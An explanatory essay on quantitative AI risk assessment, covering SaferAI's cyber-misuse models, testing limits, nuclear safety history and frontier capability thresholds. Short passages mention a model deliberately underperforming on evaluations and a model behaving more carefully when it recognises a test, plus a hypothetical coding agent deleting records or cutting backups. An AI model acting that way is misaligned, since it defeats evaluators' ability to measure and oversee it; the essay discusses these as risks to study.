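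A Bayesian network handles inputs that depend on one another. The analyst draws each uncertain quantity as a node, with arrows from the quantities that influence it, and specifies its probabilities for each combination of their values. Suppose an attack has two steps. Half of the attackers are skilled and pass each step 80% of the time, while the rest pass each step 20% of the time. Across all attackers, each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying the two rates gives a 25% chance of passing both. The correct answer is 34%, because most of the attackers who pass the first step are skilled. A network with a node for skill gives the correct figure. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies.

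### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios. For cybersecurity, they classify attacks by attacker, target and type, which gives 560 combinations. They remove the implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence systems, and favour those that are historically common or that AI is likely to help with most. They also keep a few with new features.

At the second step, they break each scenario into quantities that someone could estimate:

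expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × harm per success

The team further divides the probability of success into the steps an attacker has to complete. Smaller pieces are easier to estimate and to match to a test of an AI model. However, an expert who judges an attack as a whole may allow for routes that a list of steps leaves out, and experts who estimate the pieces may each have a different attack in mind. The team therefore stops when dividing further would add more error than it removes.

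Third, they estimate each quantity as it would be without AI, using historical rates, past cases and a specialist's review. To test the review, the team secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, though he described two of them as only a little too high. This was a mild test, because the team had warned him that the scenario might contain false values.

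The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that give indirect evidence about the quantities in the scenario. The team uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap and can be repeated on each new AI model. It considers controlled studies of people working with and without AI more informative, but these are expensive and soon out of date.

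Fifth, experts estimate how much AI would change each quantity. The team ranks a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picks about five. For each task, the experts assume it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, and estimate the chance that an attacker with full access to that model would complete a given step. Analysts connect these estimates into a curve that gives a probability for any benchmark score.

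Finally, the SaferAI team combines everything in a Bayesian network and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. This produces a range of possible annual harm, which would support a statement such as "there is a 90% chance that annual damage will exceed $1 billion". Engineers often add a small extra probability to each gate to allow for causes missing from the diagram. The SaferAI team left this out for simplicity, but acknowledged that it had not included every path to success.

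### Nine models of cyber-attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. They range from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. The paper measures harm in dollars lost per year.

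The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. It had ten quantities to estimate at each of five levels of AI ability, so each expert faced 50 estimates, in two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by giving an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, five different professional profiles and asking it for the same kinds of estimate. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

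The researchers used two benchmarks to set the levels of AI ability. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. At the time of the study, the best results they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The researchers matched each score to a task on the difficulty scale and used the experts' estimates for that task. They also calculated the risk for an AI model that could solve every task. AI models have improved since the simulations in October 2025, so the study's lower level no longer represents the best available.

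Matching scores to tasks involves some guesswork. AI models don't always solve tasks in order of difficulty, so a score of 55% doesn't correspond exactly to one place on the scale. Some steps also had no suitable benchmark. For example, neither test measures the ability to deceive people by email, yet the amateur email scenario had the largest estimated increase in risk at the lower level. The simulated experts may well be right that AI helps with such emails, but the benchmark scores provide little evidence for it.

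In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of 2025 than without it. In most cases, it rose further for an AI model that could solve every task. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed, and none was the main factor across the scenarios. Estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might slow these attackers down or mislead them. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average independently of any effect AI had on attackers.

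Human and simulated experts both estimated only one scenario, which gives some idea of how much the results depend on who supplies the numbers. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in places more than ten times as large. The human experts' average was also higher than the middle half of their own distribution, which means that a small share of very bad outcomes accounted for much of the expected loss. If the simulated experts' estimates were similarly low in the other eight scenarios, those scenarios understate the risk by the human experts' standards, though nobody knows which group is closer to the truth.

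Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### An invented example

A small calculation shows where such wide ranges come from. Suppose criminals attack a group of companies 200 times a year, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected loss is 200 × 0.02 × $2 million = $8 million a year. If AI help raises the success rate to 5%, the expected loss rises to $20 million.

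Even if all three inputs were exactly right, losses would vary from year to year. Ten attacks would succeed on average, but chance would often produce 6 or 14. Uncertainty about the inputs is a larger problem. Suppose the experts are 90% confident that there will be between 100 and 400 attacks, that between 2.5% and 10% will succeed, and that each success will cost between $0.5 million and $8 million.

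| Case | Attacks a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 200 | 2% | $2 million | $8 million |
| With AI help | 200 | 5% | $2 million | $20 million |
| AI help also attracts more attackers | 400 | 5% | $2 million | $40 million |
| Attackers also choose richer victims | 400 | 5% | $3 million | $60 million |
| Every input at its lower limit | 100 | 2.5% | $0.5 million | $1.25 million |
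| Every input at its upper limit | 400 | 10% | $8 million | $320 million |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 256. If the three errors are independent, a high value for one input will often be offset by a low value for another. If we treat each range as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the total has a 90% chance of falling between about $3.7 million and $109 million. If the errors always go together, perhaps because an expert who overrates AI does so on every question, the 90% range is the full $1.25 million to $320 million. The middle estimate is $20 million in both cases, but the average is about $34 million if the errors are independent and about $83 million if they always go together. The experts' individual ranges are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how their errors are related.

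The SaferAI team keeps some of this dependence by drawing all the inputs in each run of the simulation from a single expert. They leave out the dependence in the third row of the table, where a higher success rate attracts more attackers. They also warn that the estimates for every scenario will be too low if testers fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or if the model deliberately performs below them. They did not include this possibility, but they expect it would outweigh any other input if they did.

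The ratio of risk with AI to risk without it is less uncertain than the totals. If AI changes only the success rate, the number of attacks and the loss per success cancel out of the ratio. Assuming the original 2% success rate is right, AI multiplies the risk by between 1.25 and 5. This supports Murray and colleagues' view that their results are better suited to comparing risks than to predicting losses.

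### Tailoring the model to its setting

Each input in the example depends on something that can change. The gain from AI depends partly on what the AI model can do and partly on the attackers, since a tool that saves an expert an afternoon may let a beginner attempt an attack for the first time. The attackers' numbers and motives determine how many attacks there are. The victims' defences affect the success rate, and the victims' size affects the loss.

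The risk also depends on the AI model's safeguards, which the SaferAI models assume attackers bypass completely. If safeguards instead denied AI help in 70% of the attacks, the average success rate would be 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 2% = 2.9%, and the expected loss would be $11.6 million rather than $20 million. Murray and colleagues say they could add a factor for this, but left it out because determined attackers could still get past most safeguards. They also left out new defences, reasoning that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Both assumptions raise the estimates, and both could become outdated without any change in the AI model.

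Risk estimates for one setting may not apply in another. According to the estimates for the ransomware scenarios, AI would increase the number of attackers targeting small companies but make little difference to the number targeting large ones, even though the attackers in both scenarios are equally skilled. Applying the increase for small companies to a bank would probably overstate the danger. Similarly, an estimate for customers who give the coding agent read-only access and keep tested backups would be far too low for a customer who uses the same AI model but whose configuration file holds live credentials.

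The structure of a risk model is easier to reuse than its probability estimates. Mylius expects that analysts can reuse or adapt many parts of an STPA for other products and settings, though they would have to add the controls each real system has. For example, most companies' diagrams will include an arrow from the operations team to the agent's credentials, but the chance that the team's order comes too late depends on who is on duty.

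The SaferAI team found that they had to describe each scenario narrowly before experts could give credible estimates, but narrower scenarios left more of the total risk outside the models. They had considered modelling attacks on a single typical computer network in detail, but rejected this because it would have missed the variety of real networks and there was little data at that level. Their method also has trouble with attacks that don't yet happen. It multiplies the number of attackers without AI by the increase due to AI. For these attacks, the number without AI is zero, so the result is always zero, and someone has to choose the number of attackers with AI without a starting point.

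### Are the numbers falsely precise?

An estimate such as "$20 million a year" may be only several people's guesses multiplied together, even though it looks like a measurement. Mylius argues that quantitative methods can fail for events without precedent, and that qualitative expert judgement may suit frontier AI better because data are scarce.

The SaferAI study provides some evidence for this objection. Experts who knew how uncertain they were should have given wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average. The correlation between the two, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts and averaged 0.38. The width of some experts' ranges was therefore almost useless as a guide to how far their guesses were from the average. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the figure without AI,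 apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability.

The modellers reply that hiding the numbers wouldn't make anyone less uncertain. If two experts both say that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware, they may agree, or one may mean a 20% increase and the other a tenfold one. Figures show where they differ, and a sensitivity analysis shows which disagreement affects the total most. A numerical forecast can also be checked against what happens. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and recorded losses hardly change, its makers have to revise it. Murray and colleagues add that they give ranges, and readers can see that these are wide.

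The reply is convincing as a defence of using numbers to organise an argument, but less so as a defence of comparing the results with a limit on acceptable risk, which the team also intends to do. If a regulator set the limit at $50 million a year, the invented example would fall above or below it depending on whether the experts' errors were independent. Broad bands like those Wisakanto and colleagues recommend avoid the appearance of precision, but they wouldn't settle whether the risk was acceptable, because the range from $3.7 million to $109 million is wider than a band that spans a factor of ten.

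Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for the events they consider unacceptable. They doubt that AI developers can yet give strong guarantees of this kind, because the models' internals are so opaque. Frontier AI therefore relies more on estimates than these industries do, and has less data to support them.

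The best answer to the objection would be a record of correct predictions. The SaferAI team hopes to publish forecasts before the results of controlled studies of AI assistance are known. One of their models predicts that when AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks of a particular type, enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. Such an increase would still be hard to interpret, because AI models and criminal activity are both changing quickly, and it could have causes other than the one in the model.

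## What can be said about failures that nobody has listed?

The fault tree for the coding agent put each customer's annual chance of permanent data loss at 0.2%. That estimate could be wrong because the analyst misjudged an input, for example if agents misread instructions three times as often as the experts thought. The model could also be wrong, as when the tree treats losing the backups as independent of deleting the live data, although the same credentials give access to both. Or the tree could be missing a scenario. For example, a customer might ask the agent to cut storage costs, and the agent might shorten how long the company keeps its backups. Some months later, a disk fails and the records are gone. The tree has no branch for this loss because no deletion command reached the live database.

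### Why wider ranges don't cover a missing scenario

Experts give ranges for inputs they are unsure about. If the annual chance of a mistaken deletion is between 0.5% and 8%, and between 5% and 20% of customers lack a usable backup, the chance of permanent loss is between 0.025% and 1.6%. This range doesn't account for the shortened backups. If they add a 2% chance of loss, the true risk is above the whole range, even though the experts gave good answers to every question the analyst asked. The analyst could widen the range to 4%, but would have no reason to choose 4% over 40%, and the wider range wouldn't prompt anyone to check the backup settings.

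Ranges can also fail when the model is wrong. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The paper's other example is Lord Kelvin, who used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. More careful temperature measurements would not have fixed his estimate, because radioactivity also heats the Earth and nobody had discovered it yet. The paper concludes that choosing the most pessimistic values consistent with the data is not enough, because those values go into the same model.

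Some scenarios are unlisted only because nobody looked for them. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. Better methods would leave fewer of these scenarios unlisted, but Rundmo (2018), in *Is It Possible to Prevent Unforeseen Events?*, finds that several families of risk-analysis methods work mainly when someone has already identified the hazard. In barrier analysis, for instance, the analyst has to name both the danger and its target before asking what barriers lie between them.

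### Allowing for a flawed argument

A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million is really giving the risk on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg make the assumption explicit. If X means that the catastrophe occurs and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. The formula gives

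P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. About ten of those 11 come from the possibility that the report is wrong. If its authors refined their calculation and got one in ten million, the total would fall only to about ten in a million, so they would do better to have someone check their reasoning.

A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received the scrutiny that leading journals give. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Longer arguments also have more room for error. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, put the risk of a certain planet-destroying event below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each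 step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere.

That accelerator had been running for five years when the researchers Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the case for its safety. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so as far as anyone can tell, the accelerator was safe despite the flaw in the argument.

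The result depends heavily on P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails, which is the number people know least about. In the worked example, raising it from one in a thousand to one in ten raises the total from 11 to about 1,000 in a million. Lowering it to one in a million brings the total back to the report's own figure. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues therefore calculate how low the number would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and there were a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw in the safety report, the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think anyone who claims so low a figure should give an argument for it. The formula is more useful for showing where a safety case relies on such a claim than for producing a new estimate.

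Doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but point out that an estimate close to zero can hardly fall any further. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a CERN physicist spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, which almost any doubt would raise. If a report puts the risk at 10%, a small chance of a flaw hardly changes it. Allowing for a flawed argument therefore matters more for a claim that an AI model almost certainly cannot cause a catastrophe than for an estimate that AI will increase ransomware losses.

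A second argument can help if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total in the example falls from 11 to about 1.1 in a million. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black hole the machine produced would quickly evaporate. It also argued that, even if this was wrong, there were other reasons to think the machine was safe, including that dangerous black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Two arguments are less likely to be independent when they use the same evidence. Two teams might each conclude that a coding agent is safe, one from its test scores and the other from its testers' opinions, and both would be wrong if the tests were too easy.

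### How much can testing add?

Testing can reveal a failure whose cause nobody imagined, because the tester only needs to see that the records have gone. The difficulty is the number of tests. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* shows how to turn this into an upper limit. Setting the chance equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

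p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the approximation, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who claimed that an operation had no complications. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.3%. If the true failure rate were higher than that, at least 95 out of 100 such series would be expected to include a failure. If customers use the coding agent ten million times a year, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 30,000 failures a year. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the company would need about three million trials without a failure.

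*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use the upper limit on a failure's rate as a best guess, in order to be conservative, may make worse decisions. For example, if a company assumes a 0.3% rate for every failure it has looked for 1,000 times and never found, it will prioritize each of them over a failure it has seen in 0.2% of trials. The paper recommends using everything else the analyst knows about the system and being candid about the remaining uncertainty.

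The calculation also relies on several conditions that AI tests can easily break. If a company runs ten tasks 100 times each without a failure, and the agent's success depends only on the task, the company has in effect run ten trials, and the exact formula puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 26%. Someone also has to notice each failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports no harms to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the people checking the agent's work spot only one wrongful deletion in five, 1,000 apparently clean runs are compatible with a deletion rate as high as 1.5%.

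Real use may also differ from the tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system may be much more reliable at one site than at another. Test cases therefore have to be a fair statistical sample of what users will ask. A thousand runs on tidy test databases put no upper limit on the failure rate for a customer whose configuration file holds live credentials. Nor do tests give a limit if the system behaves differently under test. An AI model that recognises a test and takes more care could pass a million trials and still fail in one real use out of a hundred, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

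### Very high reliability

Safety standards for aircraft have asked for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much failure-free running would justify such a claim. For an observer who has no other knowledge of the system and has watched it run for *t₀* hours without failing, they calculate the chance that it will run for another *t* hours as

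R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The observer should therefore expect even odds that the system will run without failure for as long as it already has. To have even odds of another billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see a billion. An observer who starts with more confidence needs less evidence. But in one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, 1,000 hours of testing supports an expected life of a million hours only if the observer more or less believed that figure beforehand.

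Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar result at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure.

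Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the faults that appear often are removed first. In one set of test records that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly 12-fold, while the average time to the next failure grew 3.7-fold. A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one.

AI developers have some advantages over aircraft engineers. They can run thousands of copies at once, and many AI systems handle far fewer inputs than a flight computer, which may take ten a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that, for a system that receives one input a day, testers could demonstrate the same reliability in about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. But they add that checking an output often takes longer than producing it. Another program can check the number a flight computer produces, but an expert may need a day to review a task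 that took a coding agent an afternoon.

Complex software can still be very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers learned this from many copies used over a long time, and nobody has that evidence on the day of release.

### The record of nuclear risk assessment

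In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited MIT professor Norman Rasmussen to estimate the likelihood and consequences of a major reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he planned to use fault trees, powerful computers and operating data to add up the probabilities of innumerable chains of failures. The resulting report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), put the chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

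The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the study, and the Commission, by now the industry's regulator, set up a review under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis said in a television interview (*Nuclear Reactors*, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report) that his group commended the method and had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. The group also called the study's peer review defective, according to the anti-nuclear organisation WISE International. In January 1979 the Commission's chairman told Congress in a policy statement that the Commission no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable.

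Ten weeks later a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of one reactor's core melted, though little radiation escaped. By then American plants had run for roughly 500 reactor-years. If the study's figure was right, the chance of a core melt in that time was only about 2.5%, so critics could fairly be suspicious of the figure.

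The study's defenders also had a case. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's results were too optimistic by at most a factor of four, and most likely too pessimistic by a factor of 12. If these factors apply to core melts, the first would raise the 2.5% to about 10%, and the second would lower it to about 0.2%. One accident can't decide between these figures, although it fits the lower one poorly. The comparison also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, which comes close to conceding Lewis's main point. *WASH-1400* (1981), named after the study's report number, concedes less, citing an industry report that found the error bounds perhaps understated, but "not necessarily" greatly so.

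Defenders could also point to the study's list of scenarios. The study had found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that designers had concentrated on, and Three Mile Island began with a small leak that operators made worse. The list was therefore better than the study's estimate of the total risk. But human error remained hard to quantify, and the Union of Concerned Scientists later complained that risk assessments for individual plants still assumed far fewer worker mistakes than operating experience showed.

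In March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which was designed for a wave of less than six metres. The water disabled backup power at several reactors at once, and three cores melted. Analysts had usually assessed one reactor at a time, so their models tended to miss causes that would strike a whole site. But the plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a wave could exceed 15 metres and had not built defences against it, so a more complete list of dangers would not have been enough in this case.

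Regulators kept the method despite these problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission updated and extended the study in NUREG-1150, and this time asked a committee of American and foreign experts to review it. The record supports using scenario lists to find a plant's weak points, but gives much less support to using the total as proof that a plant is safe enough.

### Preparing for failures outside the list

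In 1996 the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell distinguished six levels at which an analyst can treat uncertainty. The right level depends on the decision. If a company can remove a hazard cheaply, it only needs to know that the hazard exists.

| Level | What the analyst provides | Invented example for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard | The agent can delete live records |
| 1 | The worst case | Every customer loses everything |
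| 2 | A plausible upper limit | One customer in 50 loses records in a year |
| 3 | A best estimate | Two customers in 1,000 lose records in a year |
| 4 | A probability for each size of loss | The chance that at least 1, 10 or 100 customers lose records |
| 5 | Several such sets of probabilities, to show how uncertain they are | One set if backups fail independently, another if they share credentials with the database |

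Level 5 gives the fullest account of uncertainty, but only for the scenarios that the analyst found at level 0. The worst case covers every cause of the same loss, including causes nobody listed, but the analyst still has to imagine the loss. For example, an analyst who thinks only of an agent deleting records will not consider what happens if it publishes them.

Safety margins protect against some causes of failure that nobody has listed. Engineers who design a bridge for twice the heaviest expected load don't need to know whether the extra weight will come from lorries or snow. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this works because engineers can identify the stress and because the structure responds to it continuously. Neither condition usually holds for software. An agent that safely handles 10,000 files may fail on one file with an unusual name, and nobody can say what it would mean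 to build the agent twice as strong. The margins that some AI companies add to capability thresholds assume that ability grows smoothly enough for one test to give warning before the next.

A company can also prohibit something outright, whatever the estimated probability of harm. Engineers call such a rule deterministic. For example, the company might decide that no single set of credentials may open both a database and its backups. No single command could then destroy both, whether it resulted from a misread instruction, a planted one or a cause that nobody has thought of. The rule would not stop the agent from shortening the backup period if the company had given it a separate account for storage settings. Such a rule works only if the company has identified the right thing to forbid and can enforce the ban. Rules about permissions and networks are fairly easy to check, but a rule that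 the AI model must never attempt a deletion is hard to check because the model's internals are so opaque. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe, at least for the most severe risks. Until that research succeeds, firm prohibitions will mostly apply to the equipment around the model.

Limits on exposure reduce the harm that an unlisted failure can do. Suppose 1,000 customers use the agent for a month and none loses any records. The 3/n rule puts an upper limit of 0.3% on each customer's monthly chance of a loss. The company should then expect at most about three losses in the next month if it admits another 1,000 similar customers, but up to about 3,000 if it admits a million. Littlewood and Strigini's formula also supports growing in steps. With no other evidence, a system that has not yet failed has an even chance of doubling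 its total use without a failure, but only a one-in-ten chance of increasing it tenfold without one.

Staged release works only if failures appear soon enough to stop the next stage. The shortened backups would easily pass a one-month trial, because data is lost only when a disk fails. Later customers also have to resemble the earlier ones, but trial volunteers may be unusually careful. Finally, the company has to be able to undo the release. It can switch off an agent running on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded or records that the agent has sent to a stranger.

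All these precautions are hard to evaluate afterwards. Rundmo thinks organisations can prevent unforeseen events but can't know which events a measure prevented or how effective it was. After two years without an accident, a manager may conclude that the limits on exposure were unnecessary, when they may have been the reason there were no accidents.

### Could unlisted dangers justify any restriction?

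If people may appeal to dangers they cannot name, it seems they could oppose almost anything. Ord and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for it to do so, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. This answer works for pencils but is less helpful for an AI model that is good at finding security flaws, because there are plausible dangers on both sides. Criminals might use the model to attack hospitals, but if the developer withholds it, hospitals might not find the flaws in time. There is no reason to expect these dangers to cancel out, so someone has to compare them.

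A related worry, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", is that a terrible enough outcome could outweigh everything else, however improbable it is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this objection does not apply to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. This is a fair reply to someone who dismisses the warnings as being about negligible chances, but it relies on contested estimates. A high estimate of the overall danger also does not show that a particular restriction would reduce it.

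Ord and colleagues apply their formula to their own paper and find that, even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong, a reader should raise a stated risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million. They offer this as reassurance that the method is robust, but it also shows why critics are uneasy, since a 10% chance that the method is right is enough to raise the estimate a hundredfold. The case for a restriction should face the same scepticism, because its supporters may also have made a mistake and the restriction may cause harms they have not listed.

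An unlisted danger is a better reason for measures that work against many causes, cost little and produce evidence than for stopping a particular activity, because it doesn't indicate which activity to stop. The company with the coding agent could reasonably run a month-long trial with 1,000 customers, because this might reveal a failure that nobody had thought of. To keep the agent off the market permanently, the company should have to say what danger it fears and why a further trial would not settle the matter.

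## What does a capability threshold decide, and what does it leave open?

A capability threshold is a rule that a developer writes before it knows what its next AI model will be able to do. The rule names a dangerous ability, such as finding unknown security flaws without human help, and calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them.

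### From a harm to a rule

The developer first chooses a harm severe enough to plan for. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

The developer then traces a path to the harm. Suppose the harm is a wave of ransomware attacks on hospitals. The attackers have to get into a hospital's network, spread through it, lock the files and collect a ransom. If criminals can already do everything except find new flaws in well-defended networks, an AI model would have to supply that ability. Google DeepMind analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm in this way, and defines each threshold as the minimal set of abilities a model would need.

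Next the developer sets the level of capability that calls for safeguards. This level has to fall somewhere between a model that finds one new flaw in a neglected program and a much more dangerous model that finds new flaws every week in software that hospitals rely on. The developer then tests each new model and, if it reaches the level, applies the matching safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, checks on who may use the model, and protection against theft of its weights (the numerical values that make it work).

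Every choice before the test depends on a risk model. If the risk model omits a path to harm, the developer won't name the ability that path needs, and no test will measure it.

### Ability as a stand-in for risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm, as in the aircraft standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

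Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, but that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for companies to decide much from them alone. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on those. The computing power used to train a model is easier to measure than either risk or capability, and the EU's AI Act uses it to pick out models for stricter rules. Koessler and colleagues consider it a very imperfect guide to risk and would use it only as a first filter.

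The invented ransomware figures show how a limit on risk can produce a limit on capability. Criminals make 200 attacks a year, each success costs $2 million, and 2% succeed without AI, so the expected annual loss is $8 million. If a regulator will accept $16 million, the success rate can rise to 4%, because 200 × 4% × $2 million = $16 million. If experts think AI help would raise the rate to 4% once a model can solve a certain grade of test task, that grade becomes the capability threshold. The same calculation indicates how strong the safeguards must be. If they deny AI help in 70% of attacks, the model could raise the success rate of the other 30% to about 8.7% before the average reached 4%.

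If the number of attacks doubles to 400 for reasons unrelated to AI, a model just below the threshold still passes its test, but the expected loss when attackers use it is close to $32 million, twice the limit. If companies improve their defences instead, the threshold may be stricter than it needs to be. A capability threshold therefore depends on fixed assumptions about attackers, victims and defences, and the test results won't show when those assumptions go out of date.

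Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low risk estimates. Someone also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on reducing risk, and how to treat uncertainty. But a limit stated in advance makes it harder for a company to see the estimate first and then call the risk acceptable. It also leaves the company free to replace a safeguard with a better one.

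OpenAI's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion give a severity but no probability, so they are only half of a risk threshold. The company says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for most of the dangers in its framework, but the levels it has published describe what a model can do.

### What the companies have adopted

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, is its own system for the most severe risks, while the Frontier Governance Framework serves mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with "High" capability could amplify existing paths to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open unprecedented ones.

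Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) several times, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was at version 3.0 when METR compared the policies in December 2025.

| Framework | Dangers covered | What reaching a level leads to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |
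| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber-attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation, without settled levels | No release unless safeguards bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | The company's own planned safeguards, with stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
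| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Safeguards, with conditions for halting release or development |

The promises attached to these levels differ more than the levels do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that general commitment in February 2026. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow them if others don't. It does promise to delay if it has or will soon have a model past its automated-research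 threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

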